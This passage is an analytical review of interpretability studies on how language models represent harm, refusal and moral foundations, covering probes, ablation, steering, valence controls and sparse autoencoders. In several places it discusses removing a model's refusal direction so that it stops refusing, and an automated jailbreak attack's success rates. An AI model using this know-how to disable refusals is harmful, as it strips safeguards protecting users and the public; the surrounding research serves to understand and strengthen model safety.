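Shah and colleagues read the match between the last two rows as support for a single dominant direction. But the change from 0.89 to 0.91 is only two answers out of 100, which is smaller than the standard error of about 0.03. The rows would also match if neither ablation had much effect. If the model relied on these directions to recognise harm, removing them should have changed its behaviour more, and probably for the worse.

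Steering with the first singular direction did much more. At the best setting, every answer to the 100 prompts was safe, though MMLU accuracy fell somewhat. Steering also cut the success rate of an automated attack on Llama from 94% to 50%, but left it at 100% on Qwen. These results are hard to interpret without a random direction of the same length for comparison. A singular vector also has no built-in sign, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether subtracting it moves the activations away from harm or toward it.

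Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were still right 87% of the time, and they took this as a sign that each kind of harm occupies more than one dimension. The small dataset could also explain the result. With twenty prompts and thousands of dimensions, many different directions can separate the two groups, and a 10% test split contains only two prompts.

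Better-estimated directions give a different result. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted harm directions to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts on several small models. He scored them by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. In four instruction-tuned models, removing the difference in means and fitting a new direction cut the AUROC from nearly 1 to an average of 0.60, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. When he extracted the activations another way, it fell only to 0.78. Shah and colleagues' first probes may have missed much of the difference between their two sets of prompts.

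### What ten harmless prompts can create

Directions built with the same neutral texts all contain the same vector, and using only ten neutral prompts makes this problem worse. If the 55 sets of ten "harmful" prompts and the ten "harmless" ones were all random draws from a single pool, the 55 differences in means would be pure sampling noise. They would still have cosines of about 0.5 with one another, because they all include the noise from the ten shared prompts, and the first singular direction would account for about half of their squared length. Probes also face this problem, because each has to separate its category from the same ten prompts.

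Sampling noise can't explain all of the gap between 50% and 95%, so the harmful prompts must also differ systematically from the Alpaca ones. That difference need not be harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate several collections of harmful prompts from harmless collections, including Alpaca, with accuracies above 98%. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well, with accuracies mostly above 95%.

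They then had a language model rewrite the harmful prompts to make the content innocent while barely changing the wording, for instance by turning bomb-making into bread-making. The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When the same innocent content was put in different words, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100%. The probes also classified innocent questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, as harmful 40 to 80% of the time. Much of what these probes had learned was phrasing and vocabulary.

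In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace found a direction for each of seven kinds of harm by comparing harmful prompts with Alpaca prompts. They did this at 39 stages in the training of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3. Even near initialisation, the directions separated harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts very well. Some of the final pattern of similarities between categories was already present, with violence close to financial crime and privacy further off. A network with random weights has no concept of harm, so that structure must have come from the prompts. Most of the change in this pattern happened in the first 100,000 training steps, and the seven directions never merged into one.

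Shah and colleagues' own probes generalised poorly, and worse than a direction for harm in general should have. They combined the 55 probes into a single detector, which had a mean accuracy of 0.65 on school mathematics problems and a new collection of harmful requests.

Models may still have a common harm signal. Llorente-Saguer found that final punctuation alone separated one popular set of harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, because nearly all the harmful ones ended in a full stop. After he removed the punctuation, his directions still averaged at least 0.96 on harmful collections he had not used for fitting, and at least 0.975 against harmless prompts that look harmful. Wang and colleagues' poor results on new data are partly compatible with this, because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the probe's threshold. A probe can rank new harmful prompts above harmless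 ones and still misclassify almost all of the harmful ones.

A model's weights provide a different kind of evidence. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that removing the weights that matter for producing one kind of harmful content also substantially reduced harmful output of other kinds. The weights for malware overlapped a good deal with those for physical harm, while the weights for harmful content hardly overlapped with those for trivia questions. This result doesn't depend on a probe or on ten Alpaca prompts, but it concerns producing harmful text, which may differ from recognising a harmful request.

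*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) comes closest to measuring the size of the shared part. The study put each of 24 harm-related words into the same set of prompts, so that the effects of the prompts cancel out. At the end of the model's reasoning, just before its answer, the component common to all the words accounted for 30% of the squared length and the word-specific components for 15%. At the token of the harmful word, 70 to 88% of the difference was specific to that word. How much of a harm direction is shared therefore depends heavily on where in the text researchers measure it.

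### Removing general harm from eleven categories

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied concept hierarchies, used much better data to test what else each harm direction contains if kinds of harm share an axis. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* covers the same dataset's 11 broad categories and three instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

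Each category has 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, 20 from each of its five subcategories. One pair consists of requests for a plan to grow illegal cannabis (harmful) or heirloom tomatoes (harmless) in a hidden indoor operation. The category's vector $r_c$ is the difference between the mean activations for its harmful and harmless instructions, taken at the last token of the instruction. A twelfth set of 100 pairs, spread about evenly over the 11 categories, gives a general harm vector $r_{\text{gen}}$ in the same way.

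They then removed the general vector from each category vector, using the same formula as ablation. If $h$ is the general vector scaled to length 1, subtracting the category vector's component along it leaves a remainder perpendicular to general harm:

$$u_c = r_c - (r_c \cdot h)\,h$$

For example, if $h$ were (1, 0, 0) and the vector for fraud were (3, 2, 0), the inner product would be 3 and the remainder (0, 2, 0). Park and colleagues repeated this calculation at every layer because both vectors change between layers.

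They tested the effect of a remainder by scaling it to a standard length and adding it to the activations of harmless instructions at every layer. They ran two tests on 100 Alpaca prompts. In one, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. In the other, they gave the model only the instruction and counted how often it refused.

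If the shared axis contained everything harmful about a category, the remainder would carry only subject matter, and adding it would not make an innocent request seem harmful. This was roughly true for five of the 11 categories. But the remainders for hate and adult content produced many more harm judgements in all three models, and those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects. The size of the push can't explain these differences, because all 11 pushes had the same length within each model.

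The three models ranked the categories in a similar order, especially for harm judgements. The table gives Spearman correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Models compared | Harm judgements | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

A second set of 100 innocent prompts gave consistent results. The agreement between models may come partly from the prompt pairs, since similar prompts were used to build all three models' vectors. In the published examples, the hate pair contrasts mocking an ethnic group with celebrating it, which also changes the emotional tone a lot. The malware pair contrasts deleting files with backing them up. A remainder could therefore reflect tone as well as harm, and this would produce similar results in all three models.

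A larger rise in harm judgements didn't always bring more refusals. Adding the hate remainder to Qwen raised the share of innocent requests that it judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made it refuse only 1.0% of them. The illegal-activity remainder raised that share by 5.1 points but made it refuse 7.1%. Across all the categories, though, remainders that raised harm judgements more also tended to produce more refusals, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.94 within each model.

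These results show that the general vector leaves out something the models can use, but they don't show how much, because Park and colleagues rescaled the remainders, large and small, and applied them all with equal strength. Their claim that a large shared component exists comes from Shah and colleagues, whose evidence for it is weak.

The general vector is also pooled from the categories, so it should lie close to their average whatever the model represents. If a model had no general notion of harm, and its 11 category vectors were perpendicular and equally long, pooling would still return a "general harm" vector, with a cosine of only 0.30 with each category. The remainders would keep 95% of the category vectors' length. Steering with the hate remainder would therefore be almost the same as steering with hate, and it would not be surprising if that made innocent requests look harmful.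 The size of the remainders would be the most useful number to have, because it would distinguish this case from one with a strong shared axis.

Because of the pooling, the remainders also nearly add up to zero, as they do for any equal-weight sum. Pushing toward the hate remainder therefore also pushes away from some mixture of the others. The harm-judgement test would not show whether a remainder made requests seem less harmful, because the right answer for an innocent request is already "No". Some of the five categories with almost no effect could have remainders of this kind.

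### From perpendicular to general harm in a few layers

In their last experiment, Park and colleagues added a remainder at only one layer, at the last token of a harmless instruction, and measured the cosine between the activations and the general harm vector at every later layer. The remainder is perpendicular to the general harm vector at the layer where it is added. In later layers, most remainders still raised the cosine more than random perpendicular directions did. The effect was usually strongest when they added the remainder in the middle or later layers.

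How can this happen? Take a residual stream with just two numbers, the first for general harm and the second for whatever is special about fraud. Suppose the next layer adds half of the second number to the first:

$$(x_1,\ x_2) \ \rightarrow\ (x_1 + 0.5\,x_2,\ x_2)$$

A push of (0, 1) has no general harm component when it is added, but one layer later it becomes (0.5, 1). The model has computed general harm from a signal about fraud. One might expect an evaluation that takes specific facts as input to work this way.

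The pushes were large, up to 60% of the activation's length, so the model may not behave the same way on ordinary text. If the remainders nearly add up to zero and the later layers responded in proportion to each push, then some categories could raise the alignment with general harm only if others lowered it. Most remainders raised it, so the later layers probably respond non-linearly, at least to pushes of this size.

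The finding limits what a regression at a single layer can show. A model might calculate "harmful" at layer 20 from separate signals for fraud, violence and hate at layer 12. Harmfulness would then be a sum in the sense that matters most for how the model works. A researcher who compared the directions only at layer 12 could still find that the category directions explain little of "harmful" there, because the model has not yet added the signals. At layer 20, the researcher might find that every category direction contains general harm and conclude that there is a shared axis.

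It also affects the earlier question about remainders, because Park and colleagues added them at every layer in the steering tests. Some of the extra harm judgements may therefore have come from general harm that the model built up across the layers, rather than from a separate kind of harmfulness in the remainder.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that ablating one refusal direction changes how strongly another appears in later layers, even when the two are perpendicular. It therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet only if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged throughout the network. Most of Park and colleagues' remainders would probably not be independent of general harm by this standard.

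### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

After a push toward the hate remainder, Qwen classified many innocent requests as harmful but hardly ever refused them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes fixed template text after the instruction.

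Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't separate harm from refusal. Zhao and colleagues looked at the exceptions. At the end of the instruction, the model's hidden states for harmful requests it accepted were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for harmless requests it had accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern.

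They also found that steering the model with either direction could make it refuse innocent requests, so they needed a test in which harm and refusal would lead to different answers. They asked the model "could this cause harm?", a question Park and colleagues later borrowed. Steering an innocent request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

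A reader of the online post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as refusing to answer it. The reply was that the refusal direction may work on a shallow level, by eliciting words that models typically use to refuse. If so, even the name "refusal direction" could overstate what it does. According to the post, harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do.

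The steering result also doesn't hold for every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the test with a harm direction from each of two models. Steering with the direction reversed 33% of the answers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it initially reversed 23%, but the effect disappeared when the test matched the strength of the push and added a random direction as a control.

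Llorente-Saguer studied several small models that could no longer refuse because other developers had removed the refusal direction from their weights. He measured how well he could still detect harmful requests in their activations. The AUROC was within 0.003 of its value in the versions that could refuse, so the modified models still had the information that a request is harmful.

The angle between the harm and refusal directions is less reliable evidence. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B are closest around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) instead measured how a multilingual model's activations move when it refuses. This movement grew much larger in the late layers but was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. The harm direction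 was strongly aligned across languages, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.95.

Part of such an angle can come from the method. Llorente-Saguer built two directions from the same kinds of harmful and harmless prompts at the same layer. One used the highest value of each activation over all the tokens, and the other used only the last token. Each direction separated harmful from harmless prompts well, even when applied to the activations used for the other. But the directions were about 73 degrees apart, so one would explain less than a tenth of the other's squared length in a regression. A researcher who read "harmful" at one token position and its categories at another could therefore get a very poor fit for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

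### What refusal depends on

Harm and refusal have different directions, but a model's refusals could still depend either on everything it has learned about right and wrong or only on a narrow signal of harm. Reblitz-Richardson tested this on OLMo-3-7B with 42 pairs of matched requests. He ran the model on both requests in each pair and copied part of the internal activity from one run into the other. He then measured how far the model's internal signals for refusal and moral judgement shifted toward their values in the run he had copied from.

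He first copied the full difference between the two requests, then only the part within a small set of moral directions drawn from collections of stories, fables and ethical scenarios. The table shows how much of the full effect he recovered as he enlarged the set.

| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
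| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding more moral directions kept improving the match for moral judgement, but the match for refusal levelled off after three. Copying a single harm direction recovered 33% of the effect on refusal, at least as much as copying all 16 moral directions did. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions. These estimates are rough because they come from 42 pairs, and the 95% interval for one measure of the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39).

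Ablation also suggests that refusal and moral judgement depend on largely different directions. Removing OLMo's refusal direction stopped it refusing, but its accuracy on moral judgements fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. OLMo's moral directions formed while it was learning to predict text, and later training rotated them by about 40 degrees. Its refusal direction seems to have formed mostly during that later training, since it had a cosine of only 0.155 with the nearest equivalent from before.

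Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. At layer 12, the moral directions recovered 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgement, compared with 59% for a single harm direction. Removing the model's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.60. In Qwen2.5-7B, the moral directions recovered 54% of the effect on refusal and harm alone recovered 38%, but 19 pairs were too few to tell whether refusal uses less moral information than judgement does. In a fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, refusal was more closely aligned with harm than with other moral content, though Reblitz-Richardson did not run the copying experiment on that model.

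He also compared the directions for refusing and disapproving at the token just before the answer begins. Their cosine was 0.10 in OLMo and 0.08 in Llama, which he interprets as active separation. That interpretation seems too strong. Activations at this token vary in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. Two random directions in 15 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.26 in magnitude, but nearly a third of such pairs would be closer to perpendicular than the two directions in OLMo. The copying and ablation results are better evidence that refusal and moral judgement are different.

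A model that refuses a dangerous request has to recognise the danger and then decline, and neither step is a trait like honesty or care. If a researcher built a "harmless" direction by contrasting requests that a model refuses with requests that it answers, the direction would mix a signal about the request with a signal about the reply. It might have little to do with the model's other moral knowledge in OLMo, but could reflect a good deal of it in Llama. If "honest" and "caring" failed to explain the direction, that could be because the researcher had measured refusal.

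## Morality and its six foundations

Moral Foundations Theory treats harm as one of several basic moral concerns. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and their colleagues proposed that moral judgements draw on at least five innate foundations, and later added a sixth. Each foundation pairs a concern with its violation: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion, sanctity/degradation and liberty/oppression. The theory calls care, fairness and liberty "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity "binding" because they hold groups together.

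The rival theory of dyadic morality, which Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray defend, holds that moral judgements largely reduce to perceived harm. On this view, people who condemn flag-burning do so because they think it hurts someone, even if they can't name a victim.

If a language model organised morality the way Moral Foundations Theory does, its directions for the six foundations should be distinct, with larger cosines within the two groups than between them. If it instead represented every wrong as a kind of harm, the six directions should nearly coincide, or at least share a large component, with care/harm closest to that component. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found well-separated directions for five foundations and interpreted this as support for the pluralist theory. That inference seems premature, because texts about betrayal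 and desecration also differ in subject matter, and a model that represented every wrong as a harm would still need to distinguish those subjects.

### Six probes in a small model

Reblitz-Richardson, whose study supplied the earlier cosine of 0.26, trained one linear probe per foundation on OLMo-2 1B. This model has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. Each probe learned to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, using 32 matched pairs written by a language model. Every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, but a perfect score on 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

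He defined three possible outcomes by the average cosine between the six directions. If the average is close to 1, the directions have collapsed, meaning the model detects that a text is moral but doesn't distinguish the foundations. If it is close to 0, they are isolated. Anything in between counts as integration, provided the cosines also reflect relationships known from moral psychology. Collapse corresponds to a shared axis with hardly any remainders, isolation to remainders without a shared axis, and integration to both.

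The average cosine at layer 7 was 0.26, and individual pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.33. The average stayed between 0.23 and 0.27 in layers 6 to 15, where resampling the training pairs changed the directions least. A 7-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, gave similar averages. All three models come from Ai2.

Reblitz-Richardson concluded that the foundations are integrated, but his results fit only the first half of his definition, because the relationships from moral psychology did not appear. At layer 7, the average cosine was 0.265 within the theory's two groups and 0.260 between them. His significance test could not have confirmed the grouping, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.10. The most consistent pairing was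 care with sanctity, which belong to different groups in the theory. He suggests that care involves protecting people and sanctity involves protecting sacred things.

The results don't support the harm-based theory either. At layer 7, care/harm had an average cosine of 0.23 with the other five foundations, the lowest of the six, while loyalty and authority each had 0.29. Care/harm also had the lowest average at the first and last layers. Its direction was slightly noisier than most of the others, which would lower its cosines, but not by enough to explain the gap.

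He also reports that the six directions have five effective dimensions at every layer, meaning that five principal components are needed to account for 90% of their variance. But he subtracted the average of the six directions before computing the components, which leaves at most five dimensions. Six random vectors would also need five components, so, as he acknowledges, the result cannot distinguish integration from isolation.

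He still thinks the measure rules out collapse, which also seems wrong. Suppose all six directions had a cosine of 0.97 with one another. Subtracting the average would remove nearly everything they share and leave six tiny remainders spread evenly over five dimensions. The measure would again return five, so the evidence against collapse comes only from the average cosine.

### Calibrating the cosine of 0.26

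Random directions in 2,048 dimensions would have an average cosine of about 0, but an average of 0.26 could still come from how Reblitz-Richardson built the directions. To check, he repeated the procedure on six concepts unrelated to morality: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. He then built directions for six non-moral concepts with a deliberately flawed method that contrasted all of them with the same 40 neutral statements.

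| Six directions | Average cosine | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | about 0 | |
| Non-moral concepts, each with its own matched neutral sentences | 0.013 | 0.005 to 0.020 |
| Moral foundations, each with its own matched neutral sentences | 0.24 | 0.22 to 0.25 |
| Non-moral concepts with one common set of neutral sentences | 0.53 | 0.51 to 0.55 |

The moral figure is 0.24 here because resampling the pairs adds noise. The direct estimate is 0.26.

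The random vectors rule out coincidence, and the matched non-moral concepts rule out the possibility that any six probes trained on 32 pairs each would share a component. The low average cosine among the non-moral probes can't be due to failed probes, because all six reached perfect accuracy. It also isn't the result of large positive and negative cosines cancelling out. In that case a few principal components would dominate, but the first accounts for only 18% of the total, close to the one sixth expected of perpendicular directions.

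The last row shows the artefact of a common neutral set in real data. Unrelated concepts reached an average cosine of 0.53, twice the moral figure. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the moral foundations score much lower because their matched pairs cancel the artefact. The matching probably did remove most of it, but the lower score doesn't prove that it removed all of it. By the formula for a common neutral set, a common vector only about 0.6 times as long as the typical distinctive part would produce a cosine of 0.26. Such a vector could arise if, for example, the language model that wrote the neutral sentences made them all bland in the same way. He notes that the average cosine is sensitive to the quality of the neutral sentences.

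He calls the shared component "moral-specific" relative to the non-moral concepts. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the six foundations belong to a common family, while tense, sentiment and topic don't. Six kinds of weather or six kinds of illness would probably share a component too. The 0.013 figure is good evidence that the method doesn't create a shared axis, but we can't tell from it whether morality has a stronger shared axis than other families of concepts.

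### How far the directions can be trusted

The size of the shared component also depends on the type of direction. At the first layer, the average cosine was 0.22 for probe weights and 0.41 for differences in means. The directions at that layer fell below the study's threshold for stability, so the exact gap may not hold elsewhere. If it did, the type of direction would affect how much of the shared axis a sum could explain, even for the same model and sentences. For six directions with equal pairwise cosines, the best weighted sum would explain 63% of that axis at a cosine of 0.22 and 81% at 0.41.

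Noise in the probe directions lowers the measured average cosine between foundations, which is 0.26. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the 32 pairs and retrained the probes, the new directions had cosines of about 0.82 with the originals. If the originals have similar cosines with the directions that unlimited data would give, the true average is closer to 0.4.

He also tried the Moral Foundations Vignettes, scenarios that psychologists wrote and validated. He took five for each foundation and computed differences in means in the 7-billion-parameter model. The average cosine was 0.62 at layer 8, but he used the same neutral sentences for every foundation, which can produce a high average by itself.

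The weak match between the two collections is more worrying. At layer 12, the vignettes and his own sentences gave directions for the same foundation with a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21. Within his own sentences, directions for different foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 by the same method, at layer 8. His care direction may therefore resemble his loyalty direction more than it resembles the care direction from the vignettes. Some mismatch is inevitable because five vignettes give a very noisy direction. But it would help to know whether one collection's care direction is at least closer to care than to fairness in the other collection.

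### The shared component forms early

Ai2 published early training checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, so Reblitz-Richardson could follow the six directions as the model learned. He averaged the cosines over layers 6 to 15.

| Training step | Average cosine | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96 to 0.98 |

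Some of the early rise in cosine may only reflect better probes, since noisy directions have lower cosines. Probe quality doesn't explain the later decline, because accuracy hardly changed after step 5,000. The foundations apparently became more distinct from one another during that time. The early peak and slow decline fit a shared axis that the model gradually refines. If the model had instead learned separate foundations first and then combined them into a general notion of morality, the cosine should have started low and risen after the probes were already accurate. However, an early checkpoint might only detect charged language, and the probes would look the same.

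### Dilemmas as a test of the sum

None of these results tests whether "moral" is a sum of the foundations, because that requires a direction for "moral" derived from independent data. A probe trained on all six collections together would be close to a weighted sum of the foundation directions simply because of how it was trained. The nearest published test uses dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. A conflict between care and authority is not a broader concept than care, but researchers can still test whether its direction is a combination of the care and authority directions.

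Reblitz-Richardson used a language model to write 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. Each dilemma had a matched neutral sentence, and he trained one probe per pair of foundations. His score is the $R^2$ from the regression test, which is the share of the dilemma direction's squared length that lies in the plane of the two foundation directions.

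| Plane | Best layer for each dilemma | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma's own two foundations | 0.118 | 0.091 |
| Two foundations not in the dilemma | 0.044 | 0.039 |
| Expected for a random vector | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The averages over layers are safer, since picking the best layer inflates the score. In those averages, the right foundations still explain 2.3 times as much as the wrong ones. With cosines of 0.26, this ratio would be about 6 for a pure sum and 1 for a pure shared axis, so the part of a dilemma's direction that the foundations explain looks like a mixture of both. In 14 of the 15 cases, the two foundations contributed about equally. Dilemmas that shared a foundation also had more similar directions than those that didn't, with average cosines of 0.27 and 0.20 at layer 13. The larger model gave almost the same pattern, with best-layer scores of 0.090 and 0.032.

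Some of this success was built in, because the language model was given two named foundations to write each dilemma from. That makes it more striking how little of the dilemma's direction those two foundations explain. At the best layers, 88% of the direction lies outside their plane. Adding the other four foundations raises the average share explained across layers only from 0.091 to 0.109.

Reblitz-Richardson's preferred explanation for the remaining 88% is that the model represents the conflict itself, with both claims still in tension, instead of a verdict. He has no direct evidence for this, and his own results suggest that style could account for much of the 88%. The dilemmas are very short stories, while the single-foundation sentences are plain statements. When he clustered all 21 directions, the dilemmas formed a group apart from the foundations, but this separation disappeared when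 he kept only the part of each direction within the space of the six foundations. He attributes the separation to style.

Noise must also account for some of the low 12% score. Each dilemma probe learned from only 16 pairs, and a dilemma direction counted as stable if resampled versions had an average cosine above 0.7 with it. If resampling is a fair guide to the error, a dilemma direction that was exactly the sum of its two foundations might score as little as a third in this test. The 12% is still low compared with a third, but less so than compared with 100%.

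A better test of the conflict explanation would compare each dilemma with a story in the same style where the two foundations agree, such as one where the nurse relieves the patient's pain by following protocol. This would remove the conflict but keep care, authority and the narrative style.

### Moral or merely unpleasant?

Reblitz-Richardson notes that he didn't run an important control for valence, meaning how positive or negative a text is. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, so valence might be the component that the six foundations share. His non-moral concepts included sentiment, but he compared it only with other non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic.

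The objection depends on what the moral sentences describe, and the paper gives no examples of the single-foundation pairs. If most of the sentences describe violations, all six directions could contain "something bad happened". If they mix violations with good deeds, positive and negative valence would partly cancel, and emotional intensity would be the more plausible alternative.

Language models have something like a valence axis. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) recovered one from about nine emotion names and 450 unlabelled sentences. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), text generated while steering toward positive emotions averaged 7.3 out of 10 for valence, compared with 1.1 for negative emotions.

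Scales with no moral content can also share an evaluative component. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built a direction for each of 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, from the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. In a small Llama model, the first three principal components accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the 32 directions, compared with 9% if the directions were perpendicular. The first component corresponded closely to positive versus negative evaluation. Steering a word along one scale also changed the model's ratings of that word on other scales, in proportion to the cosines between the scales. A component shared by moral directions could be another example of this evaluative component.

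Valence also affects models' moral judgements. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that in most models, positive emotions in a scenario raised ratings of moral acceptability and negative ones lowered them. The effect was weaker in GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash.

Valence may not fully explain why language models confuse moral goodness with other kinds of goodness. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) studied this confusion in *Value Entanglement*. One small Qwen model rated the grammar of a sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the grammar was perfect. To test whether valence was responsible, they wrote morally neutral sentences that were pleasant (sinking into a hot bath) or unpleasant (finding a dead rat). Across 11 models, grammar ratings had an average correlation of 0.18 with valence in these sentences, compared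 with 0.37 with morality in the original ones. The evidence from ratings of economic value was less clear, since in the same Qwen model their correlation was 0.85 with valence and 0.73 with morality.

Cho and colleagues also wrote stories to separate morality from valence, or pleasantness. In one, a stallholder who has sold almost nothing all morning runs after a customer to return an overpayment. In another, the stallholder has sold out by noon and keeps the money. A language model's ratings of morality and valence had been perfectly correlated in the original sentences, and the stories lowered the correlation to 0.57 in the grammar set. The Qwen model's moral ratings still predicted its grammar ratings after adjusting for valence, with a correlation of 0.30, down from 0.38, so moral content has its own effect on these ratings. But this analysis used ratings rather than directions, so it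 can't show what Reblitz-Richardson's six probes have in common.

The shared component could also be a general evaluation of conduct. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) compared moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, with pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence. For example, inspecting a tent before a camping trip is wiser than forgetting to, but not more moral. Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs.

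In 14 models, Liga and colleagues selected the ten attention heads whose effect on the answer most distinguished moral pairs from neutral ones. They then measured these heads' share of the total effect on new pairs. The share was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 (interval 0.92 to 1.07). When they left the word "morally" out of the prompt, the ratio was 0.90, and the heads carried an equal share for pairs in which something good or bad merely happened to a person. Adding a single direction at the end of the prompt also shifted moral and non-moral verdicts alike.

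The models could still tell the norms apart. When asked which kind of norm a pair involved, they gave the annotators' answer the highest probability 81 to 92% of the time. In seven of eight models, removing a direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11% and weakened other verdicts less or not at all. So only a small part of a moral verdict seems to be specific to morality.

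The shared component of the six foundations may not be equally general. Liga and colleagues contrasted better conduct with worse, whereas Reblitz-Richardson contrasted moral sentences with neutral ones. His directions could share a signal that a text is about morality, whether the conduct is good or bad.

A next step would be to remove a valence direction from all six foundation directions and recompute their average cosine. A large drop would show that much of the shared component was valence. If there were no drop, valence could still account for much of it, because valence doesn't seem to be confined to one direction. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) removed a valence direction from another small Qwen model and trained a new sentiment probe on what was left. The AUROC fell only from 0.909 to 0.907.

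### How a study of pain handled the same problem

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, wanted a direction for pain specifically, not for negative experience in general. They wrote sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain. Their five control categories were fear, other negative emotions (mainly anger and disgust), bad events, bodily sensations that don't hurt, and neutral content. All but the last share something with pain. They subtracted the average activation for all the controls from the average for pain, then removed the main directions in which the controls vary.

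They report the overlap between pain and two negative states for this method and for a simpler one that contrasts every concept with the same neutral sentences. The figures are averages over 23 to 25 models.

| Cosine of the pain direction with | Contrast with all controls | Contrast with common neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Negative emotion | 0.21 | 0.77 |

In a regression, negative emotion would explain about 4% of the pain direction with the first method and 59% with the second. Both figures are partly artificial. The first is too low because subtracting sentences about negative emotion pushes the pain direction away from negative emotion, and the second is too high because both directions contain the same neutral average. Neither cosine therefore shows whether pain is distinct from negative emotion.

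Tagliabue and colleagues also tested the directions on conversations that might distinguish pain from negativity. In some, the user mistreated the model, for example by insulting it or rejecting its work, while in others users described their own suffering. Readings along the pain direction averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the mean for mistreatment of the model and 0.60 below it for the users' suffering. Readings along the fear and negative emotion directions were higher for the users' suffering than for mistreatment of the model. If the pain direction tracked only negativity, it should have shown the same pattern.

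The equivalent for morality would first replace the neutral sentence in each pair with one that is equally unpleasant but has no moral content, such as a sentence about a landslide destroying a house. If the six foundation directions still had a clearly positive average cosine, the shared component could not be valence alone. The test texts should then include misfortunes that are nobody's fault and wrongs that everyone involved enjoys.

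## Moral concepts broken into sparse autoencoder features

In the studies so far, researchers chose the narrow concepts in advance from a safety dataset's categories or a psychological theory. If a model's representation of morality has different components, a regression on those concepts will leave a large remainder without showing what it contains. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an alternative because they learn a list of directions from the model's activations.

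### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that learns to copy a language model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of strengths $z_i$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$z = \sigma(W h + b), \qquad \hat h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i + c$$

Training sets the matrix $W$, the constants $b$ and $c$, and the directions. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero, so an SAE can add a direction but never subtract one. Each direction in this dictionary is a feature, and it fires on a text when its strength is above zero.

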